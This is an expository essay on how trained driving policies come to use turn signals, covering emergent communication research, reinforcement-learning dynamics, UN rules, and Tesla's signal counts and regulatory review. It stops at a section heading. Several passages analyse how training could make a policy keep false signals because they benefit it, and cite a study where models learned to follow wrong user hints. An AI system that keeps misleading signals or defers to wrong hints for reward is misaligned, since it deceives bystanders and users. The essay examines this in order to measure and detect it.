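# How learned policies come to signal their intentions to bystanders

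## What a signal of intent is, and how training can produce or lose it

A signal of intent, such as a car's turn signal, is an act, light or message that shows others what an agent will do next, and that the agent produces because others respond to it. Engineers have long programmed such signals into machines by hand. Many newer machines instead run on a policy, a function (usually a neural network) that maps what an agent observes to what it does. The policy learns its behaviour from recordings of people or by trial and error, so whether it signals, and whether strangers can understand the signals, depends on what the training contained and rewarded.

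When a rule-based driving system, whose behaviour engineers have written out, chooses to change lanes, that choice also switches on the indicator. *Turn Signal design*, a documentation page for the open-source self-driving program Autoware, says the indicator should come on three seconds' travel before the start of the lane-change path (60 metres at 20 metres a second) and must stay on until the path crosses the line into the next lane. The three seconds follow Japanese traffic law.

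Under this rule, the program has to pick one blinker when two manoeuvres come close together, and the developers concede that its choice can look unnatural, though not wrong. In Autoware's *Lane Change design*, the indicator also comes on before the program has found a path and checked it for collisions, so a car may signal a lane change that it then does not make. Even then, the light comes on because of the program's intention to change lanes. In some driver-assistance systems, the signal starts the manoeuvre instead. According to Kia's *Highway Lane Change Assist operation*, a page from an owner's manual, the driver pushes the turn-signal lever and the car changes lanes if the way is clear.

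A trained network contains no such rule. Autoware's learned *diffusion planner* outputs a trajectory and, separately, a turn-indicator command. Within the network, only training makes the two agree. The indicator output is recent. Autoware lists it among the additions in version 1.0, from September 2025, and the notes on the first public release, two months earlier, mention only route planning. End-to-end training, in which one network goes from sensor input to driving without a hand-written planner, also removes the explicit lane-change decision that an engineer would have used to switch on the indicator. An engineer can still add a rule that sets the indicator from the planned path, but a bystander can't see whether the signal comes from that rule or from the network.

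How useful a turn signal is depends on what else an observer can see. *DeepSignals* (2019), a paper on software that reads other vehicles' lights, gives the example of a parked car, which without its turn signal can look as likely to stay parked as to pull out into traffic.

### Signals, cues and conventions

Slowing before a corner reveals a driver's intention to turn, but the driver slows in order to get round the corner. Such behaviour is a cue, meaning that it reveals an intention although nobody produces it for that purpose. The distinction between cues and signals comes from biology. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of an injured deer, whose limp shows a wolf that it is easy prey but does not benefit the deer. It also cites the biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper, who define a signal as an act or structure that changes the behaviour of others,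 evolved because of that effect, and works because the receiver's response also evolved. Individual learning, like genetic evolution, selects among behaviours, as the same entry points out. A trained policy can therefore have signals in much the same sense, provided that training produced the act because of its effect on others.

One can test that proviso by removing the audience during training and checking whether the act persists. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, did this with pairs of agents that played simple games with random payoffs and could each send a message without penalty before acting. In the smallest games, the messages predicted the sender's next action, with a score of 0.202 on a measure where zero means no relation. When the researchers instead trained agents with messages scrambled before delivery, so that no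 message could influence anybody, the score was still 0.198. The same network produced both messages and actions. Its inner layers had sorted situations by the action to take, and the messages reflected this sorting as a by-product. When a separate network produced the messages, the score fell to 0.028. The messages were therefore cues, although they would have looked like signals to anyone who had only a list of messages and actions.

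Cues can turn into signals. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 1 Summary*, on animal communication, describes how this usually happens. One animal already watches another for some tell-tale movement, and the sender happens to exaggerate that movement slightly. If both gain from the exaggeration, it grows. A robot arm that swings a little wide so that people can see which cup it is reaching for is exaggerating its movement in the same way. Roboticists call such motion legible, meaning that an observer can quickly infer the goal from the motion so far. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, argue that robots should show intent mainly through motion and add explicit displays where the motion stays ambiguous. That seems right for an arm at a table but suits a car less well, because by the time a car's path has made a lane change obvious,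 the car is already moving into the lane.

Lights and words get their meaning by convention. A flashing lamp on the left means "left" because everyone expects it to, though other conventions could also work. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis analysed how such meanings arise, using a game between a sender who knows the state of the world and a receiver who has to act on it. Any signal can come to stand for any state, as long as the sender and receiver want the same outcome.

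A bystander is a person or agent whom the policy affects but who took no part in its training and does not share its reward. Billings and Blumstein (2018) recount how an early theory of animal communication treated the sender as a manipulator and left out the fact that the receiver, too, is under natural selection and so is not a bystander. A cyclist behind a self-driving car is a bystander, because nothing the cyclist does today will change a policy that has already finished training. Cyclists learned to read turn signals from human drivers, so the policy has to fit that existing convention.

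### Three questions

This raises three questions about any learned policy: whether it learns a signal that bystanders can read, whether it keeps that signal as training continues, and whether the signal is truthful.

A policy may learn to use indicators from human recordings, then lose the habit in a later round of training that rewards only progress and safety. It may also keep a signal but use it to mislead. A signal is honest if it matches what the agent goes on to do. A mismatch is an error if the sender gets no systematic benefit from it, and deceptive if the sender keeps it because of the benefit. Applying this distinction doesn't require knowing what a machine is thinking, since it depends on how the mismatch affected reward during training.

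There is little evidence from real streets. In *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026) reviewed about 400 publications on vehicles that share information and coordinate, and found that testing is still concentrated in simulation, curated benchmarks and offline protocols. A simulated driver responds to a turn signal only if someone built or trained it to.

### What training does to a signal

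Imitation learning trains a policy to match what people did in recorded situations, so the policy copies their rate of signalling, omissions included. Jokhio, Olleja and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring turn signal usage patterns in lane changes*, call the turn signal a direct and unambiguous way to convey a lane change, but note that drivers do not always use it. In *Turn Signal Usage Rate Results* (2012), a field study of 12,000 turning vehicles, drivers signalled only about half of their lane changes.

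In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how faithfully models copy behaviour in text puzzles, which are far from traffic but let them compare the copy with exact known figures. They trained small language models on nine million games by a scripted player who, when a tool failed, switched to another with a set probability. After one failure, the script called for a switch 21 per cent of the time and the models switched 22 per cent of the time; after two failures, the figures were 57 and 56 per cent. When a rule seldom came up in the games, the models' copy of it was less responsive to the evidence. If the same is true of driving data, a policy's signalling should be least dependable in the manoeuvres that its recordings seldom show.

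Even after a policy learns how often drivers signal, the software must still turn that probability into a decision to switch the light on or off. Suppose the recorded drivers signalled 49 per cent of their lane changes, and nothing in the scene shows which ones. If the software always picks the likelier of "on" and "off", the car never signals a lane change, but it would signal every one if the drivers had signalled 51 per cent of theirs.

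Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect more reward. In a common version, the policy attempts the same situation several times, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward across those attempts. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) summarizes the principle as "Grow what is above average": actions with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

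A turn signal does not move the car, so it can affect what happens next only through somebody who sees it. Suppose a car attempts the same lane change twice, with the same steering, speed and traffic, but with the signal on only the first time. If a driver in the next lane sees the signal and opens a gap, the car merges sooner and gets more reward, so signalling has a positive advantage over not signalling. If the simulated drivers ignore signals, both attempts unfold identically and get the same reward, so the advantage is exactly zero. Unless the designers reward the signal directly, reinforcement learning can reward it only through the reactions of those who see it.

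What happens to a behaviour with zero advantage is less settled than the zero itself. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the training of a large language model, describes the growth of a behaviour with an equation borrowed from population genetics:

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\, \pi(1-\pi)$$

Here π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, L is the logarithm of its odds, g is how far its rewards lie above those of the alternatives (in standard deviations), and κη is a constant of the training recipe. When g is zero, π does not change, and Reflection AI describes such behaviours as frozen at the rate they had when reinforcement learning began. On this account, a car that had learned from people to signal half its lane changes would keep signalling half of them. The equation has some support from a companion equation for reward, which predicted the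 gains in 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79 after the constant was fitted on one run.

But the equation describes averages, and real training works from samples. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) likens the resulting noise to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is when it neither helps nor harms its carrier. It finds that the noise shrinks with the square root of the group size, so going from 4 attempts to 64 cuts it to a quarter. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) argues that when a problem has several equally correct answers, the usual group-based method does nothing to protect the mix of answers, which can then drift at random. In a simulator where nobody looks at the light, on and off are equally correct answers. Nothing corrects a signalling rate once it has drifted, so "frozen" is probably too strong a word for a long training run.

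Many training recipes also add an entropy bonus, a small reward for acting unpredictably that keeps the policy exploring. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes the result as selection plus diffusion. If no other reward depended on a car's lamp, diffusion alone would leave the light on half the time whatever the car was about to do, so bystanders could learn nothing about the car's intentions from it.

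Training can also make an unrewarded signal more or less common if the signal is correlated with behaviour that training changes. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the average level of any trait changes by its covariance with whatever training makes more probable, even if the trait is not part of the reward. They trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a hint from a user, and rewarded only correct answers. When the hints were right at least half the time, the models followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. The same could happen in driving. If the drivers who signal in the recordings also leave large gaps, a reward for large gaps will increase signalling too, and a reward for quick merging may reduce it.

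These studies concern language models and text games, so their numbers do not apply to cars, except for the zero, which follows from how the method computes its updates.

Even when listeners are attentive, a policy must try a signal to learn it. The factor π(1−π) is about 25 times smaller for a behaviour that appears in 1 per cent of attempts than for one that appears in half. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that when the recorded games showed the right switch in at most 1 of 232 decisions, none of 90 runs learned it, and reinforcement learning reduced the small probability the models had given it by between a quarter and a half. With four to eight times the training budget, 15 of 20 runs did learn the switch at the 1-in-232 level. Human drivers use their indicators often enough to give a policy trained first on recordings many examples, but the recordings contain no examples of a lamp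 that none of the drivers had, which makes its use much harder to learn.

Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the other agents are copies of the policy in training. It can solve the problem of the inattentive listener, since the copies may learn to respond to one another's signals, but those signals may not be the ones humans use. Suppose a car can go left, right or straight on, and its lamps have three states. There are six ways to pair the states with the manoeuvres one to one. Copies that share a pairing do equally well with any of the six, so the reward doesn't favour the one that human drivers use. By Lewis's result, shared interests are enough to give a signal a meaning, but they don't determine which meaning it gets. Agents also don't always settle on one common language. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey, describes agents for which a word means one thing when they send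 it and another when they receive it.

So high reward in self-play gives little assurance that bystanders will understand an agent's signals. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) sets a harder task, in which agents have to communicate the first time they meet. The common test is cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs to see whether they understand each other's signals. People may still not understand the signals of agents that pass this test.

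### One hundred moments on the road

Suppose an observer watches a car at 100 moments, and the car changes lanes after 10 of them. Policy A signals at 8 of those 10 moments and at 2 of the other 90. Policy B signals at all 10 and at 30 of the other 90.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Signals in 100 moments (frequency) | 10 | 40 |
| Share of lane changes with a signal (coverage) | 0.8 | 1.0 |
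| Probability that a signal means a lane change (truthfulness) | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Information about lane changes, in bits | 0.26 | 0.14 |

B signals four times as often as A and signals before every lane change, but no lane change follows three-quarters of its signals. Without seeing the light, a bystander who knew how often the car changes lanes would put the chance of a lane change at 0.1. A's signal raises that to 0.8, while B's raises it only to 0.25. The last row of the table gives the mutual information, the measure behind the scores of Lowe and colleagues. Here it is the average amount by which seeing whether the light is on or off reduces a bystander's uncertainty. Knowing for certain whether the car will change lanes would reduce that uncertainty by 0.47 bits. A's light provides a little over half of that reduction and B's less than a third.

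B's one advantage is that it never changes lanes when its light is off, whereas A does so in 2 of the 90 moments when it shows no light. A cyclist for whom a single missed lane change could be fatal might reasonably prefer B, even if it meant braking 30 times for nothing, though people rarely keep responding to false alarms.

Coverage is the easiest of these figures to collect and the easiest to score well on without signaling usefully. A car that left its indicator on all day would have a perfect coverage of 1.0 but a truthfulness of 0.1, and its signal would carry no information. Rewards can have the same flaw. If designers reward a policy for having the light on during lane changes and don't penalize it for having the light on otherwise, B earns more than A. Truthfulness also depends on the road. If B drove on a stretch where it changed lanes in half of all moments, with its habits otherwise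 unchanged, the probability that its signal means a lane change would rise from 0.25 to 0.75. A careless count of coverage can also include signals that start as the wheels cross the line, too late to warn anyone.

We can't tell from the counts alone whether B's 30 false signals are errors or deception. If drivers behind B brake whenever its light comes on, and B gets more reward for the clear road this gives it, training will keep the false signals. If B gains nothing from them, they are errors. Finding out would require comparing B's reward with and without the false signals. Switching on the light carries no penalty in itself and doesn't commit the car to anything, which makes it close to what game theorists call cheap talk. Any penalty for a false signal therefore has to come from somewhere else.

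In practice, B's less reliable signals also make A's less informative, because bystanders usually cannot tell which policy a car is running. If half the cars run A and half run B, 18 of every 50 signals that bystanders see come before a lane change. A bystander who sees A's light can therefore expect a lane change with a probability of only 0.36, though the probability would be 0.8 if all the cars ran A. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that deception can last as long as it does not harm receivers too much, and gives the example of the harmless kingsnake, whose stripes keep predators away only where venomous coral snakes are common enough.

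## Turn signals in cars driven by a neural network

Turn signal law developed on the assumption that a human driver would operate the signal. An older text of UN Regulation 6, available from the legal database Lexaris, defines a direction indicator as a device that, "when operated by the driver", signals the driver's intention to change direction. The regulation is part of a United Nations system of vehicle rules that European countries apply and the United States does not. As cars have taken over more of the steering, regulators have had to decide who or what must switch on the signal, and how long before the car changes direction.

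### What the UN rules require

Regulation 79, on steering equipment, still leaves the decision to change lanes to the driver. In the text hosted by MarkLines, a car-industry information service, an automated lane change begins when the driver deliberately switches on the indicator and ends when the indicator goes off. Law Insider's *Common use of Lane Change Procedure Clause in Contracts* reproduces the timing. The car may start moving sideways no earlier than one second after the procedure begins. The lane-change manoeuvre itself, which follows the drift towards the line, must begin between 3.0 and 5.0 seconds after the driver's action. As in Kia's system, switching on the indicator is the command to change lanes, so the signal can't differ from the car's plan, though the lane may still be blocked.

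Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive on motorways without the driver's supervision. The version that UNECE, the UN Economic Commission for Europe, published with lane changes included requires the system to switch the indicator on and off itself and keep it on throughout the lane change. How long it must signal beforehand depends on the country's traffic rules. Before changing lanes, the system must also judge whether another vehicle might enter the same gap, and the regulation lists that vehicle's indicator first among the things to consider. If another car is where the sensors can't make out its indicator, the system generally has to stay in its lane unless it can tell that the two paths won't conflict.

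Regulation 171 covers systems that steer, brake and accelerate while the driver supervises. Its original text, on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires the system to use the indicator to notify road users of an upcoming sideways manoeuvre. It must signal a lane change at least three seconds before the manoeuvre starts, during which a car at 130 km/h covers 108 metres. The system may give less notice if national traffic rules allow that and other road users still get enough warning.

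Another paragraph of Regulation 171 suggests that its drafters did not want safety to depend on the lamp. When a car is approaching in the next lane, the system may pull out only if that car would not have to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared. To allow for the approaching driver's reaction time, the calculation assumes that braking starts 0.4 seconds into the manoeuvre if the system has had the approaching car in full view for at least one second while moving sideways, and 1.4 seconds into it otherwise. The driver behind therefore has at least 1.4 seconds to react to the car's sideways drift, and the calculation ignores the three seconds of flashing.

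These paragraphs deal mainly with missing and late signals and contain little on false ones. The system must switch the indicator off in a timely manner once it resumes lane keeping, and it must inform its own driver when it cancels a lane change. None of the paragraphs limits how often a car may signal and then stay in its lane. They also set a three-second minimum without a maximum, whereas Regulation 79 allows at most five seconds.

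A manufacturer can meet these rules with hand-written code or a trained network, since they concern what a bystander sees. Regulators are still adapting older rules to newer systems. In October 2025, the UN working party on lighting backed a change that would make the general rules on switching on indicators compatible with systems under Regulation 171, and sent it on for adoption in March 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement to the 04 to 06 series of amendments* (2025). GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) includes a clarification on the repeatability of algorithms that are not rule-based. This matters for turn signals because a trained network may signal in one test run and not in the next.

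### What the planners output

An end-to-end network makes no separate lane-change decision that could switch on the turn signal, and it may have no output for the signal at all. Many research planners are tested on two benchmarks, NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, which neither reward signalling nor penalise missing or false signals. NAVSIM, which is built from recorded drives, scores the car's planned path over the next four seconds on collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort, and its second version added red lights and lane keeping. Bench2Drive runs the planner in the CARLA driving simulator, takes steering, throttle and brake commands, and checks whether the car completes its route without collisions or traffic offences. A planner could rank first on both without ever signalling, so researchers who compete on them have little reason to train one that signals. Autoware's learned planner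 has an indicator output, which neither benchmark measures.

If an engineer adds a rule that sets the indicator from the planned path, a four-second path makes it hard to give three seconds' notice. The crossing into the next lane has to appear in the last second of the plan, which is the least certain part. A planner that revises its path twice a second makes about six revisions in those three seconds, and if any of them drops the crossing for good, the car has signaled a lane change it won't make. The engineer could make the rule wait until the plan settles, but this would shorten the notice as well as reduce false signals.

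*Making the World React Realistically* (Hu, Chang and colleagues, November 2026) uses a rule of this kind in a simulator that surrounds a test car with background cars and renders the scene as camera images. The background cars first learned to drive by imitating recorded trajectories. Reinforcement learning then adjusted their behaviour so that the distributions of time to collision, peak acceleration and relative speed matched those in real driving logs. Their network outputs only movement. A state machine, a small hand-written program that switches between fixed states, sets their lights based on their planned movement. It turns on the brake lights when the planned deceleration passes a threshold. It turns on the indicator for an intended lane change before any sideways motion is visible, and keeps it blinking once a second until the lane change is over.

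Neither the imitation objective nor the reward for the background cars includes a term for the turn signals. The researchers wanted realistic signals and got them by writing a rule by hand to control the lamps.

In a quarter of the scenarios, the rendered lights indirectly affected how the test car drove. The car ran a planner called Alpamayo 1.5 on images from a front camera. The figure includes the effect of brake lights and comes from 288 difficult six-second scenarios, so it is no guide to ordinary traffic. Still, it means that a learned planner can respond to other vehicles' lights, and reinforcement learning favours signalling only if something responds to the signals. Most earlier simulators of this type could not have shown this, because they gave each vehicle's lights fixed colours or, at best, replayed the recorded ones. When a background car braked or changed lanes in response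 to the test car, its lights were unrelated to what it was doing.

A planner trained in the new simulator might learn to rely too much on turn signals, because every background car signals its lane changes. On real roads, many drivers change lanes without signaling, so an unlit turn signal is much weaker evidence that a car will stay in its lane.

The trained system with the most published data on signals is Tesla's, called Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in the United States. It controls speed and steering on highways and city streets while the driver watches. Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission in support of European approval, describes a neural network that learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans" and finds its trajectory by "continuous probabilistic optimization". The description lists predictability and an understanding of traffic rules among the properties that emerge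 from this learning, but does not mention the turn indicator. Tesla has not published whether the network sets the indicator itself or whether a hand-written rule sets it based on the trajectory or the navigation route, so outsiders can judge the signals only by their results.

### Signals per thousand miles

Tesla's submission includes a count of how often its cars signal. The count covers 2 June to 9 September 2025 and compares the system with people driving Teslas that have active safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

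| Roads | System, signals per 1,000 miles | Manual driving, signals per 1,000 miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American highways | 775 | 724 | +7.1% |
| Other North American roads | 1,659 | 1,668 | −0.6% |
| European highways | 1,032 | 834 | +23.8% |
| Other European roads | 2,328 | 1,567 | +48.5% |

The system's North American figures come from 524 million miles of use by Tesla's customers, and its European figures come from about 249,000 miles of use by Tesla's own trained test operators. Tesla takes a higher signalling rate as a sign of better signalling and less neglect.

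A rate per mile combines how often a car turns or changes lanes, how often it signals when it does, and how often it signals when it doesn't. A car could produce the 775 signals in 1,000 highway miles by making 775 lane changes and signalling all of them, by making 1,300 and signalling about six in ten, or by making 600, signalling every one, and signalling another 175 times without changing lanes. As with the two policies compared over 100 moments, we can't distinguish useful signals from useless ones by the count alone.

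Signalling rates also depend on where the cars drive. The system signalled more often than people on highways, but across all North American roads it signalled 1,151 times per 1,000 miles and people signalled 1,320 times. The system did 57 per cent of its miles on highways, where cars signal less, while people did 37 per cent of theirs there. The mix of roads may also affect the comparison within the "other roads" category. In Tesla's mileage figures for 2025, local streets made up 12 per cent of the system's non-highway miles in North America and 21 per cent of people's. If local streets have the most turns per mile, the system could be signalling better at each turn despite its small shortfall in this category. Tesla suggests that the distribution of driving may explain the shortfall.

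That explanation doesn't account for the large gap in Europe, because there too the system drove a smaller share of its non-highway miles on local streets (13 per cent, against 19 for people). But test operators, unlike commuters, have reason to look for junctions and roundabouts, and Tesla's separate tests on fixed routes in six European cities included 6,974 roundabout tests. Tesla's confidence interval for the system's rate on these roads is very narrow, from 2,319 to 2,336, but it reflects only chance variation in the count and doesn't correct for routes with more turns.

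Tesla acknowledges that its fleet comparisons do not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that drivers choose when to switch the system on. Drivers may also have switched on some of the North American turn signals themselves. Tesla argues that the European data show the system's true performance because the operators intervene as little as possible, which implies that customers' inputs affect the North American figures.

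Another study in the same submission compares safety during lane changes and covers 377 million of them with the system on, from 6 October to 26 November 2025. It cannot show what share of lane changes were signalled, because Tesla defines a lane change in this study as crossing a lane marking while the turn signal is active, and the cars record an event only when both happen. The data therefore exclude lane changes without a signal and signals without a lane change. This makes both coverage and truthfulness 100 per cent by definition, for the system and for people.

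Dividing the signals in one study by the lane changes in the other wouldn't give a reliable rate of signals per lane change. The studies cover different months, and Tesla moved from version 13 of the software to version 14 around October. The manual drivers in the lane-change study also all own cars with Tesla's newer hardware and have opted in to the system.

Tesla wanted to compare collisions and near misses, and the definition may even bias that comparison against the system. If drivers who don't signal also crash more often, leaving them out makes people look safer than they are. Tesla's collision data still can't be used to learn much about false signals, because it would not include a driver who brakes for a Tesla's false signal and is hit from behind by a third car.

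### How well people signal

Tesla supports its use of the signal count by citing Ponziani's *Turn Signal Usage Rate Results*, in which drivers did not signal in half of their lane changes and about a quarter of their turns.

These rates make Tesla's North American numbers puzzling. If people in Teslas signalled as often as Ponziani's drivers did, and the system made the same manoeuvres but signalled every time, it would give about twice as many signals for lane changes and a third more for turns. The total should therefore rise by at least a third, but it rose by 7 per cent on highways and fell slightly on other roads. People in Teslas may signal far more reliably than the drivers Ponziani watched, the system may make fewer manoeuvres per mile than people do, or it may also leave out signals. Tesla's data are compatible with any mixture of the three.

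The 48.5 per cent increase on European non-highway roads is about what one would expect if the system signalled whenever Ponziani's drivers neglected to and otherwise drove as they did, or if it signalled exactly as people do but drove routes with 50 per cent more turns.

A network trained on human driving might neglect its signals less often than the average human does. Tesla says that it trains on high-quality driving, and if it picks recordings of people who signal, the training data will contain fewer omissions for the network to copy. It is unknown whether Tesla considers signaling when it selects recordings.

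### An early signal, and the US investigation

A turn signal can mislead people even when the car goes on to make the turn. The owner of a 2025 Tesla Model 3 in California complained to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, that in self-driving mode on a navigated route, the car signals 500 feet (about 150 metres) before a turn, regardless of its speed or any side streets and driveways in between. According to the complaint, reproduced in VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11702268*, drivers waiting to pull out of those side streets think the Tesla is about to turn in, and this has caused several "close calls".

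A car that signals 500 feet before a turn at 25 miles an hour is signalling nearly 14 seconds ahead. The California driver handbook, which the owner quotes, recommends about 100 feet, or a little under three seconds at that speed. Because the car does eventually turn, a tally of signals and turns would count its signal as truthful. But the signal is false for a driver in the first side street, because people generally take a signal to refer to the next opening. The convention therefore includes how early a signal starts, and a policy can break it even when it uses the correct lamp on the correct side.

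If the distance is fixed, it may also be a clue to how Tesla produces the signal. People tend to signal from farther away when they drive faster, and a network that imitated them would probably do the same, whereas a simple rule tied to the navigation route could easily use one distance for every speed. But the report of a fixed distance is one owner's impression, without measurements.

NHTSA's investigation of the system concerns failures other than signaling. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which opened investigation PE25012 on 7 October 2025, covers an estimated 2.9 million Teslas and lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries. The most common complaints are of cars running red lights or moving into oncoming lanes. Some complainants alleged that the system gave no warning of what it intended to do, and the investigators write that they will assess "any warnings to the driver",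 meaning the person inside the Tesla. The document does not mention turn signals, so it is not evidence of how well the system uses them.

In four crash reports, six complaints and one media report summarized by NHTSA, a Tesla allegedly drove straight on from a turn-only lane or turned from a lane meant for going straight. Other drivers expect a car in a turn-only lane to turn, whether or not it is signaling. A flashing turn signal would have reinforced that mistaken expectation, and the lack of one would have conflicted with it. NHTSA's summary doesn't include whether the cars were signaling.

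### Approval in Europe

Tesla sought its European approval under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law, which allows exemptions for new technology that conflicts with existing rules. Its submission summarises five requests for exemption from Regulation 171:

- to start manoeuvres on its own on highways, without asking drivers to keep their hands on the wheel
- to do the same on other roads
- to start manoeuvres even when the car has detected an inattentive driver or is warning one
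- to corner with more sideways acceleration than the regulation allows
- to exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases, to keep up with surrounding traffic.

Tesla calls its network's way of planning a path incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations", but none of the five rules it listed as needing relief from concerns turn signals. Presumably it expects the system to meet the signalling rules.

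RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's FSD Supervised on 10 April 2026, according to The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla's FSD Supervised* (2026). In its announcement, RDW stressed that a car with the system is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible. It also warned that the American and European versions of the software are not comparable. Tesla's American signal counts are therefore a poor guide to how its cars signal in Europe, even apart from their other problems.

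RDW supplemented Tesla's data with more than 3,000 hours of its own testing on tracks and public roads, according to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, which followed a debate in the Dutch parliament in June 2026. By then, nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". The explanation doesn't define a relevant incident, but a false turn signal that only made a cyclist brake would probably not count as one. It also gives no results for turn signals, and RDW notes that manufacturers' commercially sensitive information limits what it can release.

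In its letter *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council asked RDW whether it had approved the system in line with Regulation 171 except at the points of conflict. If it had, the regulation's indicator rules apply to these cars in full. The council also asked whether RDW had known of NHTSA's investigation into traffic violations, which was still open when the council wrote in April.

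The exemptions that let the system start manoeuvres by itself affect signalling indirectly. Under Regulation 79, a person decided on every lane change before the turn signal came on. When the system starts the manoeuvre, the driver may learn of it from the turn signal, like everyone else, and has less chance to catch a false signal before others see it. Like Tesla, UN regulators are moving towards system-initiated manoeuvres. According to GlobalAutoRegs, their working party adopted a draft revision of Regulation 171 despite Norway's objection that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring assistance systems too close to automated driving.

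Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe in October 2026, after Germany had called the old name misleading (Lambert 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). In the United States it is still called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Seven EU countries allowed the system when the name changed, according to Auto Bild's *Warum benennt Tesla den Fahrassistenten um?*, and Tesla was seeking approval in more, according to Moon (2026), *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is now called Assisted Driving in Europe*.

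### Data that would show how often the signals are false

To measure false signals, Tesla or a regulator would have to log every signal, including those not followed by a turn or lane change. Each entry would record when and where the indicator came on, which side it was on, whether the driver or the system switched it on, and what the car did next. A second log would list every turn and lane change, identified from the car's movement alone, and how long the car signalled beforehand, if at all. The first log would show how often the car made the move it had signalled, and the second would show how often it signalled before a move and how early. Comparing these figures across software versions would show whether retraining changes how the system signals.

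Someone would also have to decide what counts as a false signal. Most drivers would forgive a car that signals left and then stays in its lane because the gap has closed. They would be less forgiving of a car that signals left and goes right, or that leaves its indicator on for a mile. Other cases include signals that come on one side street too early and lane changes that the driver cancels by taking over. A single rate for all of these would be hard to interpret, so the log should record why each signalled manoeuvre didn't happen.

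Measuring how often the signals are false would not require a large sample. If 1 per cent were false, a random sample of about 9,500 signals would be enough to estimate that share to within 0.2 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. A car gives that many signals in about 4,100 miles, at the rate Tesla reports for its test cars on European non-highway roads. Tesla's operators recorded almost 426,000 signals in Europe in the summer of 2025, so the company may already have the raw data.

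Some of the observations should come from outside the car, because its own log can't show which side street a waiting driver thought the signal referred to. A camera at the junction can at least record whether that driver pulled out or held back. RDW already requires monthly rather than yearly reports on the system, and could ask for the signal logs with them. Even complete logs would not show whether training had rewarded a false signal, which would make it a deception rather than an error. An investigator would need to know what Tesla's training rewards to tell the two apart.

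## Simulated traffic trained by self-play, with no signal lights

Unlike Tesla, researchers who train cars in simulation usually publish their full reward functions. Several groups have used self-play, and in most of their simulators the cars have no lamps and can't send messages. A car sees where the others are and how they move, and it can influence them only by moving. These studies show which road conventions arise among such cars and how closely they match those of human drivers.

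### Road rules from a reward for speed and safety

Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, trained simulated cars to drive to random destinations at junctions and on a highway. A car gained one point for arriving and lost one for hitting something or leaving the road. It also lost a little for jerky driving and for the distance it still had to go. Both cars in a collision lost the same amount, whoever had caused it. No part of the reward depended on lanes, traffic lights or priority.

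Each car sensed its surroundings through a simulated lidar, which measured the distance to the nearest object in many directions, up to 50 metres away. The car also kept its last few readings, which showed how other cars were moving. The researchers blanked a random share of the readings to make perception worse.

The paper reports seven behaviours that resemble human road rules. The cars stopped at traffic lights, kept to lanes, let the first car to reach a junction leave first, sorted themselves into fast and slow lanes on a highway, kept their distance from the car in front, and slowed down for pedestrians on a crosswalk. The seventh behaviour came from an experiment that gave the cars a one-bit message channel modelled on turn signals. In the other six experiments, the cars could communicate only by moving.

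The evidence for these behaviours is uneven. Cars respected the first-come order about 85 per cent of the time at a junction copied from a real one. They kept a safe distance 98.45 per cent of the time, against 99.56 per cent for human drivers in recordings, but the test was lenient. A distance counted as safe if the car behind could slow to the speed of the car in front before reaching it, assuming the car in front never braked, so two cars travelling bumper to bumper at the same speed would pass.

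The cars' behaviour depended most on noisy perception and crowding. Cars that could clearly see an empty junction could cross safely on red, and did so more often than cars with noisy perception. When the researchers blanked a quarter or half of the lidar readings, the cars obeyed the lights more and kept to their lanes more consistently. Training worked poorly when three-quarters of the readings were blanked. When there were few cars at a junction, they drove around its centre as if it were a roundabout, but when there were eight, they crossed in two lanes on the right-hand side of the road.

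A traffic light gives a car information about cross traffic that the car's sensor may have missed, so the light is more useful when the sensor is bad and useless when there is no other traffic. Turn signals probably also help most when the road is busy and the movement of other cars is hard to read, so a simulator with sparse traffic and perfect perception gives cars little reason to learn to use them.

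The cars sometimes settled on a different version of a rule from the one humans use. Pal's traffic lights showed three numerical values instead of colours. After training, the researchers watched each policy drive and labelled the values red, yellow and green to fit what the cars did. Cars from one training run could therefore go at a value that makes cars from another run stop. On the highway, the faster cars ended up on the right and the slower ones on the left, the reverse of the custom in countries that drive on the right.

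### 1.6 billion kilometres among copies

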